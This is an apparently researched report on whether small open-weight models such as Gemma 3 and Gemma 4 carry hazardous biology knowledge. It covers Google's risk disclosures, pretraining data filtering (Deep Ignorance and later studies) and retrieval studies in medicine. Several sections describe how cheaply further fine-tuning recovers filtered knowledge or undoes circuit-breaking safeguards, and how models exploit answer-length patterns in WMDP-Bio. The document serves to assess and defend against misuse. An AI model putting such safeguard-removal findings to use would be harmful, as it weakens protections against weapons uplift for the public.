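A small model should be compared with the models that a potential misuser could otherwise have used. Google advertised Gemma 3 as the most capable model that runs on a single graphics card or equivalent chip, and its launch chart showed competitors needing up to 32 data-centre cards. Someone with one graphics card at home could not have run those competitors at full size, but could have rented the hardware or used a hosted copy. That would have cost money and involved a provider who might notice the misuse. These obstacles matter least to a well-funded group.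 For a lone beginner, the better baseline is the best model that already ran on one card, such as Gemma 2 27B. The SimpleQA scores suggest that Gemma 3 27B contained hardly more factual knowledge than Gemma 2 27B, though it was much better at reasoning.

Google did not measure the marginal risk. The report does not compare Gemma 3's hazardous knowledge with that of any existing open model, or estimate how much those models had already helped anyone. Google added that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. That is mildly reassuring, but a developer is unlikely to hear about misuse of a model that runs offline on someone else's computer.

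The argument also weakens with repetition. Each developer can point to earlier models, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each release might add very little while the total grows a good deal, so an assessment of only the latest release will miss the cumulative change.

### Gemma 4 and the earlier finding

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 in four sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a fifth size in June. The smallest model, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, a count that excludes large tables from which each layer looks up a few numbers for each token. With the tables and other components included, it has 5.1 billion parameters.

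According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. The match is uneven, and the fraction is closer to a fifth when counting total parameters, which Li found to be the better guide to factual knowledge.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B, thinking | Gemma 3 27B, not thinking | Lead of E2B in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 37.5 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
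| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 29.1 | 14.9 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 21.9 | 19.3 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 42.4 | 1.0 |
| MMMLU | 67.4 | 70.7 | −3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 67.6 | −7.6 |

E2B is far ahead of the older model in mathematics and programming, about level on GPQA Diamond, and behind on the two broad exams. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so E2B's one-point lead there amounts to two questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, so a 7.6-point deficit there is too large to be chance. The simplest explanation is that a year of better training taught a much smaller model to reason at least as well as the older one, but did not fit as much knowledge into it.

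Gemma 4 can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and Google used this thinking mode for the Gemma 4 scores. Google DeepMind's model card marks the Gemma 3 scores "no think" because Gemma 3 had no such mode. Thinking helps most in mathematics, so some of E2B's lead there comes from the extra computation it uses on each answer. With a thinking mode, Gemma 3 27B would probably have won on GPQA Diamond and widened its lead on MMLU-Pro. The knowledge gap between the two models may therefore be wider than the table suggests. The earlier comparison between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 27B showed the same split, and neither of those models had a thinking mode.

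The scores for the other sizes are harder to interpret. E4B, which has 8 billion parameters in total, scored 69.4 on MMLU-Pro, higher than Gemma 3 27B. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, twice its predecessor's GPQA score. Both tests require knowledge and reasoning, so the gains could come mostly from thinking. SimpleQA scores would help separate the two. Google published them for Gemma 3 but lists none for Gemma 4 in the technical report or the model card.

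A small model can score better on AA-Omniscience, the test of expert questions by Jackson and colleagues, than a larger model that answers more questions correctly. This is because the index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an admission of ignorance as zero. In an independent evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives E2B a score of −24 and E4B −20, both much better than the 31-billion-parameter model's −45. These scores don't necessarily contradict the link between size and knowledge. A hypothetical model that answers 10% of the questions correctly and 34% wrongly and declines the rest scores −24, while another that gets 20% right and 65% wrong scores −45, despite giving twice as many correct answers. Artificial Analysis gave no accuracy figures with the index scores, but the small Gemma models may do better because they more often decline to answer instead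 of answering wrongly.

Gemma 4 answered many more questions correctly when it could use search. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 26-billion-parameter version scored 8.7% without tools and 17.2% with search, while the 31-billion-parameter version rose from 19.5% to 26.5%. With search, the smaller model scored almost as high as the larger one did without tools. Humanity's Last Exam does not test hazardous knowledge, and some of its answers may be online. But the results show that Google was able to test Gemma with search, so it could have run a CBRN test in the same way.

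The 2025 finding may still hold for E2B in its narrow form, since the model probably recalls no more specialist facts than Gemma 3 27B did, and perhaps fewer. But E2B reasons better, which could make it more useful to someone who supplies the facts. The 2025 finding is too weak to rely on for the 31-billion-parameter model. Li's results suggest that this model's knowledge of obscure facts has grown much less than its exam scores, but only a new test could confirm this for CBRN subjects.

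### What Google published about Gemma 4's risks

Neither the technical report nor the model card for Gemma 4 mentions CBRN. Both describe tests against Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google ran these tests without safety filters and reported "minimal policy violations" at every size. Dangerous content includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so the tests may have included questions about weapons, but Google doesn't list the test questions.

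Even a low violation rate, meaning that a model rarely produces forbidden content when asked, would not show whether the model refuses to share dangerous knowledge or lacks it. The difference may hardly matter for a closed model, but it matters a great deal for an open-weight one, because users can train it to stop refusing.

Google also wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as its Gemini models, and that it upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Since Google tested Gemini 2.5 for CBRN capabilities, it may have tested Gemma 4 for them too. The documents give no result, so it is unclear whether Google found little CBRN knowledge in Gemma 4, relied on a Gemini assessment, or judged the question unimportant because of other open models. In its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google promises only the same "infrastructure security protocols" as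 for its proprietary models.

Google tested Gemma 3 because the model had improved in science. By that 2025 standard, Gemma 4 was due for a new test, since Google claimed it made a "leap in performance" in science and mathematics. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 42 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with a gain of 8 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

Google also expects people to retrain these models. In its launch announcement, it encourages developers to fine-tune Gemma 4 for their own tasks, counts more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models, and mentions a biology project with Yale University as a success. Google's technical report and model card don't describe any test of Gemma 4, at any size, like OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, so they don't show how much hazardous knowledge the models could gain from further training.

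## A model trained without hazardous biology: Deep Ignorance

Google's tests did not show whether size or training text limited Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons. Researchers can isolate the effect of the text by training models of the same size on different text. O'Brien and colleagues did this in August 2025. Their team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained a series of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on the same collection without its documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

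Like the small model in the argument from limited capacity, the filtered models lack the specialist facts. But here we know that filtering the training data is the reason, and the unfiltered model of the same size shows what they would have learned without it.

### What the filter removed

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and accepts any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training pass this step. A small classifier, trained largely on papers that specialists had labelled, then checks the rest and rejects those it classifies as hazardous biology.

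O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and rejects every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage, which used more scientific text. The weak filter is the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Even the most compute-intensive version they tried added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

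The word list is deliberately broad. On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the unwanted subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The strong filter must therefore have discarded a lot of harmless biology.

### A test that rewards the longest answer

Deep Ignorance measured the result with WMDP-Bio, which has a serious flaw. Someone who knows no biology can get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing randomly.

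To find out how far models could exploit such patterns, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the team removed these and kept the other 868 as a stricter multiple-choice test. They also built a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which a model never sees the options side by side. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and picks the most probable answer.

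| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, the 405 removed questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of everyday scenes) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
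| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

On the full benchmark, both filtered models did worse than the longest-answer rule. The loss was clearest on the cloze test, where the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance. The weak filter removed more than four fifths of that margin, and the strong filter removed all of it. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the filters removed only 42% to 50% of the margin above chance, which seems to leave the models with a fair amount of biology knowledge.

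Much of this remainder may be skill at taking tests. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three larger models, chose correctly on 54.67% of all questions without reading them. After subtracting the 405 that the team removed, its score on the stricter test without the questions works out as

(0.5467 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 = 291 / 868 ≈ 34%.

The filtered models scored 34% and 35% on the same test when shown the questions. With 6.9 billion parameters, they are probably worse at guessing than Llama 3.3 70B, so they may retain some real knowledge, but their multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of it.

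The opposite worry was that the models did badly because the filter had removed too many exam-style documents for them to learn the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

A failed experiment gives another reason to distrust the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous-biology papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the training text, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. Instead, the filtered models' scores rose on several measures. False information is unlikely to have taught the models correct answers, and the team suspects that the documents made them better at exploiting patterns in the test.

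Filtering did little harm to performance on other benchmarks. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is probably due to chance variation in training, since removing virology should not help a model predict the last word of a story.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the tests on other small models, including Gemma 3 4B, which Google had rated "low" without publishing scores. The instruction-tuned version scored 63.9% on the full WMDP-Bio, 53.7% on the stricter multiple-choice test and 38.1% on the cloze test. It beat the team's own unfiltered model by 11 points on the full benchmark but by less than 2 points on the cloze test, so the full-benchmark score may overstate its knowledge. Google used different questions, so its rating could still be right.

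### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Most safeguards suppress knowledge that a model already has. A developer trains the finished model to refuse certain requests or to perform badly on a subject, but the facts stay in the parameters. A model trained without text on the subject has no such facts to recover. Both kinds of model can get the same low score when tested as released, so the score doesn't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or never learned.

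O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a suppression method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before any tampering, the two methods performed about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but lowered cloze scores slightly less.

The team then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models could quickly answer WMDP-Bio questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so they must have kept the knowledge after circuit breaking. A well-meaning company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo a suppression safeguard without noticing.

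Filtering training data can keep specialized knowledge out of a model, but it apparently does little to prevent toxic or harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more likely to follow bad examples when a prompt was full of them. They suggest that a model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without precise knowledge. Expert biology depends on exact facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a filter can find most of those documents.

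### Further training on the missing subject

Someone determined to misuse the model would train it on the missing subject rather than on Wikipedia. The team tried this with 305 million tokens of text for up to 10,000 steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the parameters. The text came from about 24,000 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. These included the papers the exam questions were based on, so it would be hard to find better material for passing the exam.

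WMDP-Bio scores rose for all the models, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered ones stayed "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model. They count a model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered score. The filtered models therefore regained less than the 8 to 9 points they had lost on the stricter multiple-choice test and less than the 10 to 12 points lost on the cloze test. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered level after little training.

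Lack of exposure is a better explanation for the filtered models' shortfall than lack of capacity, which cannot be the cause because this much text takes up only a small part of what a model of their size can hold. If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, they contained more than 40 billion tokens, and the further training supplied less than 1% of that amount. Models also need to see a fact many times to store it reliably, and each paper appeared only twice, though important facts probably recur across papers. More text or more repetition might well have closed the gap.

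O'Brien and colleagues distinguish resistance, which makes tampering harder, from robustness, which would withstand any amount of tampering, and they claim only resistance. Stephen Casper, a co-author, went further in the University of Oxford's announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. The model's scores rose with that training, so they do not support so strong a statement.

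This resistance would cost little to overcome. The team's four training runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50. They conclude that anyone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since the filtered models had not caught up when the runs ended, but a run several times as long would still be cheap.

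O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 training steps could easily run thousands, but they think the real obstacle is getting good training text. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on dangerous subjects might be harder to assemble than text on a harmless stand-in. That sum includes the exam questions, so the papers alone cost less. Maiwald and colleagues note that their price applies only if a suitable collection of text already exists, and that some people could not carry out the training at all. Neither study measured how much text a misuser would need, or how good it would have to be.

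### The same questions with the answer supplied

A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. To test this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. They then asked every model each question twice, once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it (open-book).

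The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions. They came near to the unfiltered model when the relevant text was supplied, though O'Brien and colleagues report that a small gap remained. They suggest that the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the supplied text. A model can evidently use a passage on a subject it was not trained on.

Circuit breaking reduced open-book scores because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, whatever the source of the information. The team therefore recommends using it with filtering. But every defence in the study failed when the team trained the model further on the subject and also supplied passages.

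The open-book result shows that a model trained without hazardous biology can still use information it is given, but does not show whether the model's help adds anything. Claude was instructed to write questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so anyone who had the abstract could have answered them without a model. In 2025 the team similarly argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool offers limited uplift because people could use the search tool themselves.

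The lead author has since changed his mind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) writes that the footnote relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says he knows how to program but still gains a great deal from AI agents that run his experiments. By analogy, a model could help someone who already has the relevant papers by applying them. The analogy is reasonable for work on a computer, but laboratory work may differ because an agent cannot supply practical skill in the same way.

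Other limits of the experiment also make its reassuring result less secure than its worrying one. The models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, after little more than a quarter of the text that Google used to train even its smallest Gemma 3 model. The models handled only text, had no training as chatbots, and answered one question at a time. A model that reasoned better would probably get more out of a supplied passage. Readers of O'Brien's earlier LessWrong post also objected that a clever enough model might reconstruct missing knowledge from general science. Li found that better reasoning has not helped models with obscure facts, which weakens this objection for isolated details, but less so for anything that follows from principles the model knows.

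On the other hand, the test was easier than real use because the team gave each model the right passage. A real user has to find that passage among sources that may be irrelevant or wrong, and the test doesn't show whether small models can do this themselves.

### Later filtering studies

Few outsiders could repeat an experiment like this, because training models from scratch is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000. Commercial developers have the money but publish little. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for the project, calls them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

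Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text on CBRN weapons. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model exceeded chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

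This result agrees in direction with that of O'Brien and colleagues, but it is modest and comes from a model that knew little to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but they found that a filter's accuracy on sample documents poorly predicts its effect on the trained model. One of their classifiers scored highest on sample documents written by a language model, yet adding it as a second check slightly raised the trained model's CBRN score. A developer that reports only that it filtered its data has therefore shown little about how much hazardous knowledge its model has. OpenAI's results with filtering were weaker still, which O'Brien and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the other two studies.

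In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later used medicine as a harmless stand-in, which let them train many models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and see how the results changed with model size. They compared removing whole documents with hiding medical words and phrases inside documents they kept. For the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding words and phrases did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology than removing documents did.

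They expressed the effect as wasted computation. Their largest model with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. With word-level filtering, the fraction was one seven-thousandth. Both effects grew with model size. Filtering removes less from a small model because a small model learns less of a specialist subject in the first place.

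Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models on medical articles until the models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Overcoming document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much text as overcoming a suppression method applied after training. Overcoming word-level filtering took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues reported a far larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold over circuit breaking.

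In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training collection. Their filtered 1-billion-parameter model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text. O'Brien's models had not caught up after about 3,000 times as much training.

One study measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, and the other measured how well it answers exam questions. Next-word prediction depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas answering an exam question requires knowing the fact itself. A novel's worth of text is too little to teach medicine, so most of this quick recovery probably came from the model adjusting to the way medical papers are written. An assessor who hears that a filtered model resists tampering, or that it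 doesn't, needs to know which of the two was measured.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried combining filtering with suppression. At regular intervals during training, they trained the model not to predict some of the medical documents they had removed. At 1 billion parameters, recovery then took about twenty times as much text as with filtering alone, with little loss in general text prediction, though the total of 2.1 million tokens is still small. In their smallest model the increase was only threefold, which again suggests that such safeguards work better in larger models.

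Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the same question in models trained on protein sequences instead of English. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The largest lost the most ability with these proteins, and further training on the removed data restored almost all of it. In the most expensive case, the computing cost between $47 and $79.

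| Study | Removed subject | Largest model | Further training and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Partial recovery of exam scores after 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Undisclosed | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Full recovery of text prediction, after 1.5 to 13 times as much text as with suppression |
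| Glarou and Jaggi, filter alone | Medicine | 1 billion | Full recovery of text prediction after 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | Full recovery of text prediction after 2.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Almost full recovery for less than $80 |

In all the studies, filtering removes knowledge selectively. The amount of further training needed to restore that knowledge differs between studies, partly because their definitions of recovery differ, but every measured amount is small compared with training a model from scratch.

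O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper was "too rosy". He argues that a robust safeguard would have to stop a released model both from learning the unwanted subject and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the text. He thinks developers cannot build one by scaling up known techniques, because the science needed does not yet exist.

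## Small models that look things up in medicine and biology

An open-book test like the one by O'Brien and colleagues supplies the right passage, which someone would otherwise have to find. Researchers can use harmless expert questions to study how much looking things up compensates for missing knowledge, because they can publish the questions, documents and scores. Most of this work is in medicine, with some in chemistry.

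### From a question to an answer

Suppose a woman's ankles have swollen since she started taking amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug. Her grandson asks a small model whether the drug is the cause and whether a water tablet would help. To answer from documents, the model has to write a search query, then find, judge and combine sources.

A model needs medical vocabulary to write a good search query. A search for "swollen ankles" brings up pages on hot weather, long flights and pregnancy. Doctors call the swelling peripheral oedema and class amlodipine as a calcium channel blocker, and a search with those terms leads to drug trials. Finding sources then takes less medical knowledge because the search engine ranks the results, though the model still has to notice when they don't answer the question.

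The sources will probably conflict. A forum post attributes the swelling to salt, a leaflet mentions the risk of heart failure, and a trial reports swelling in patients on twice the woman's dose. To judge them, a reader needs to know that swelling from this drug becomes more common at higher doses, and that a placebo-controlled trial is better evidence than a forum post.

Finally, the model has to combine the remaining sources. One explains that amlodipine widens small arteries, which pushes fluid into the tissue of the legs, and another that water tablets make the kidneys remove salt and water from the body. If neither mentions that water tablets usually do little for this kind of swelling, the model has to work that out, and then suggest asking the doctor about a lower dose or a different drug.

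In this example, prior knowledge matters most for framing and judging, and reasoning matters most for combining. Doctors prescribe amlodipine so often that even a small model can probably answer without looking it up. With a rare drug, it might lack both the answer and the search terms to find it.

### MedRAG and its uneven gains

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* as the first systematic evaluation of medical retrieval. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, three from medical exams and two from research literature. Their software, MedRAG, searched 54 million snippets from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia, and placed the 32 best matches before each question. The models reasoned step by step with and without the snippets.

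MedRAG used the exam question, without the answer options, as the search query, so the models did not frame the query or find the material themselves. The scores reflect only how well they judged and combined the material the software retrieved.

| Model | Reading limit in tokens | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,384 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 10.9 |
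| Mixtral (8 × 7 billion parameters) | 32,768 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 8.1 |
| Meditron (70 billion, medical) | 4,096 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 4,096 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 3.1 |
| PMC-LLaMA (13 billion, medical) | 2,048 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 0.5 |

With retrieval, GPT-3.5 scored almost as high as GPT-4 did without it. But retrieval also raised GPT-4's score, so when both models used it, GPT-4's lead only shrank from about 13 points to 8.

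PMC-LLaMA, the one small model, gained almost nothing from the snippets. Its short context window is a simpler explanation than a general inability of small models to use documents. The snippets averaged 221 tokens, so 32 of them come to about 7,000 tokens, more than any of the bottom three models could take in at once. Today's small models have much longer context windows, so this result is weak evidence about them.

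The gains also depended heavily on the type of question, and were largest where a single document came close to stating the answer. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.0% to 67.4% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research findings, and from 74.3% to 90.3% on the other literature set. On the three exam sets, it gained only 1.6 to 2.8 points, and GPT-4 lost 1 to 3 points. Xiong and colleagues point out that PubMed contains papers closely related to the literature questions, whereas helpful snippets for exam questions can be hard to find.

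### Newer small models and the remaining gap

Later studies tested small models that could fit more documents in their input. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,932 chemistry questions, with and without five retrieved documents. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical question sets, also with five documents. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o, using 16 passages.

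Each row of the table compares a small model with a larger one under the same conditions. The rows for Nourbakhsh and colleagues use PubMed abstracts.

| Comparison | Small model: alone, with documents | Large model: alone, with documents | Gap: alone, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (Zhong and colleagues) | 24.4, 30.7 | 30.2, 37.7 | 5.9, 7.0 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B and o1 (Zhong and colleagues) | 24.4, 30.7 | 50.0, 58.1 | 25.6, 27.5 |
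| Medical exams, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | 82.8, 80.9 | 86.4, 86.9 | 3.6, 6.0 |
| Medical exams, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | 83.3, 79.7 | 85.6, 84.3 | 2.3, 4.6 |
| Exam-style cases, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) | 49.4, 45.8 | 71.1, 70.5 | 21.7, 24.7 |

In every row, the gap between the small and large models is wider with documents than without. In chemistry, both models gained accuracy, and the larger one gained more. In medicine, the small models lost accuracy, while the large ones lost less or gained slightly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried medical textbooks and two collections of health questions and answers from the web. The gap grew in seven of the eight combinations of model family and document collection.

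The absolute scores in that study should be read with caution. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% there without documents on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, while Kim and colleagues measured 52.8% for the same model on the same set. The 28-point difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the model, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tasks in English and Chinese, found that retrieval helped on every task and, again, helped larger models more. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 in a system that searches PubMed. Retrieval did little for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions and helped the 72-billion-parameter version most. With the system, the three scored 67.2%, 71.1% and 76.4% on PubMedQA.

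The chemistry average hides a much less reassuring result. On Mol-Instructions, a set of open-ended questions about molecules and reactions, documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 24.0 to 41.1, above the 31.6 that OpenAI's far stronger o1 scored without documents. On ChemBench4K, a multiple-choice set, documents lowered the small model's score from 27.3 to 25.9 but raised o1's from 41.6 to 58.4. An assessor who relied on only one of these sets would misjudge how retrieval affects a small model.

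A small average change in accuracy can also hide large effects on individual questions. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave Gemma 3 4B three retrieved passages for each of 1,273 questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the passages corrected 156 wrong answers and made 145 right answers wrong, which together amount to almost a quarter of the questions. MedGemma 4B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, scored 53.3% without passages and slightly less with them.

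Buskila's passages were explanations of answers from a different exam, so a better collection might have helped more. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) used textbooks for the same exam questions and found a significant improvement, running on a single consumer graphics card. Models with medical training used the passages better than general models, which suggests that prior knowledge helps models understand passages as well as recall facts.

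### Where small models lose the evidence

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each of the four steps for 200 questions, since final scores don't show which step failed. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the licensing exam. The experts made 80,502 judgements.

Only 22% of the passages that the search software returned were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The search did worse on exam-style questions, probably because their long case histories contain many details that lead the search to irrelevant passages. Both models received the same passages, so the poor search results cannot explain the gap between them.

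The models differed more in how well they picked out relevant passages from those they received. Fewer than half of the passages that each model cited were relevant, but GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages available and Llama 3.1 8B only 28%. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, close to GPT-4o's 97.1%. When it cited an irrelevant one, the figure fell to 85.5%, while GPT-4o's fell only to 95.2%. A model with enough knowledge of the subject can write a correct statement even when the passage it cites is irrelevant, but the smaller Llama model depended more on the quality of its sources.

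Llama also invented sources. About 38% of its citations referred to nothing in the passages, and the checkers could not find 77% of those anywhere. So about 29% of all its citations were probably fictitious, compared with 1–2% for GPT-4o. A beginner who tried to follow up the fictitious ones would waste a lot of time.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues isolated the steps after the search by choosing 100 PubMedQA questions for which all the search methods had found relevant text. With the best search method for each model, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 41% to 58% and the 70B version from 41% to 66%. Neither size of Qwen2.5 improved, so a larger model does not necessarily use good evidence better. When the team mixed in 20 unrelated documents, all five models did worse than with no documents. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but most of the drops were 10 points or more.

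Kim and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the model's first answer as a new query and filtering out irrelevant passages. Llama's score rose from 67.2% without retrieval to 76.2% on MedQA, the licensing-exam set, and from 52.8% to 64.8% on MedMCQA. GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA without documents and gained nothing from the same method, so its lead shrank from 25 points to 16. The retrieval scores are the best from six different numbers of passages, so they slightly overstate the benefit.

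Small models can therefore recover much of what they lose in retrieval without a larger model. But the remedy relied on outside expertise, because the filter was a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the team had trained on the medical experts' judgements of relevance. A query built from a first answer also depends on that answer containing relevant terms to search for. A model that knows some medicine will probably mention the right condition or drug even when its conclusion is wrong, but a model that knows no medicine may not.

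### Whether an ignorant model searches worse

Casper and colleagues list among the open problems for open-weight models whether a model that knows a field is better at looking things up in it. Human experts find answers in their own field on the web more effectively than other people do, so the same could well be true of language models, but they know of no direct test in large models. They ask for a comparison of models that are ignorant of a field with models that are competent in it, both using retrieval on complex real tasks.

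Assessors need to know how much a lack of domain knowledge worsens a model's searching to judge data filtering and small size as safeguards. The lack of knowledge still offers some protection when the model is online if it makes searching much worse, but little if the model searches nearly as well without it. The medical studies cannot answer this question because most of them use separate software to do the searching, and their small models differ from the large ones in reasoning as well as knowledge.

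Later research on search agents, which are models that write their own queries and search repeatedly, comes closer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined large agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. More than half of the agents' queries started from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in search results. When the testers removed every document that supported the right answer, the agents averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search. The agents had apparently been using the web largely to confirm guesses.

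The testers then wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, which the agents could not have learned in training. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. The drop could mean that ignorance makes searching harder, but much of it may reflect the loss of memorized answers, since the agents could answer roughly 20% to 45% of the BrowseComp questions from memory, given four attempts. The test also doesn't show how a model would search in a field it never learned, because an agent that has never heard of last month's earthquake still knows how people write about earthquakes, while a model without biology lacks the vocabulary of the whole field.

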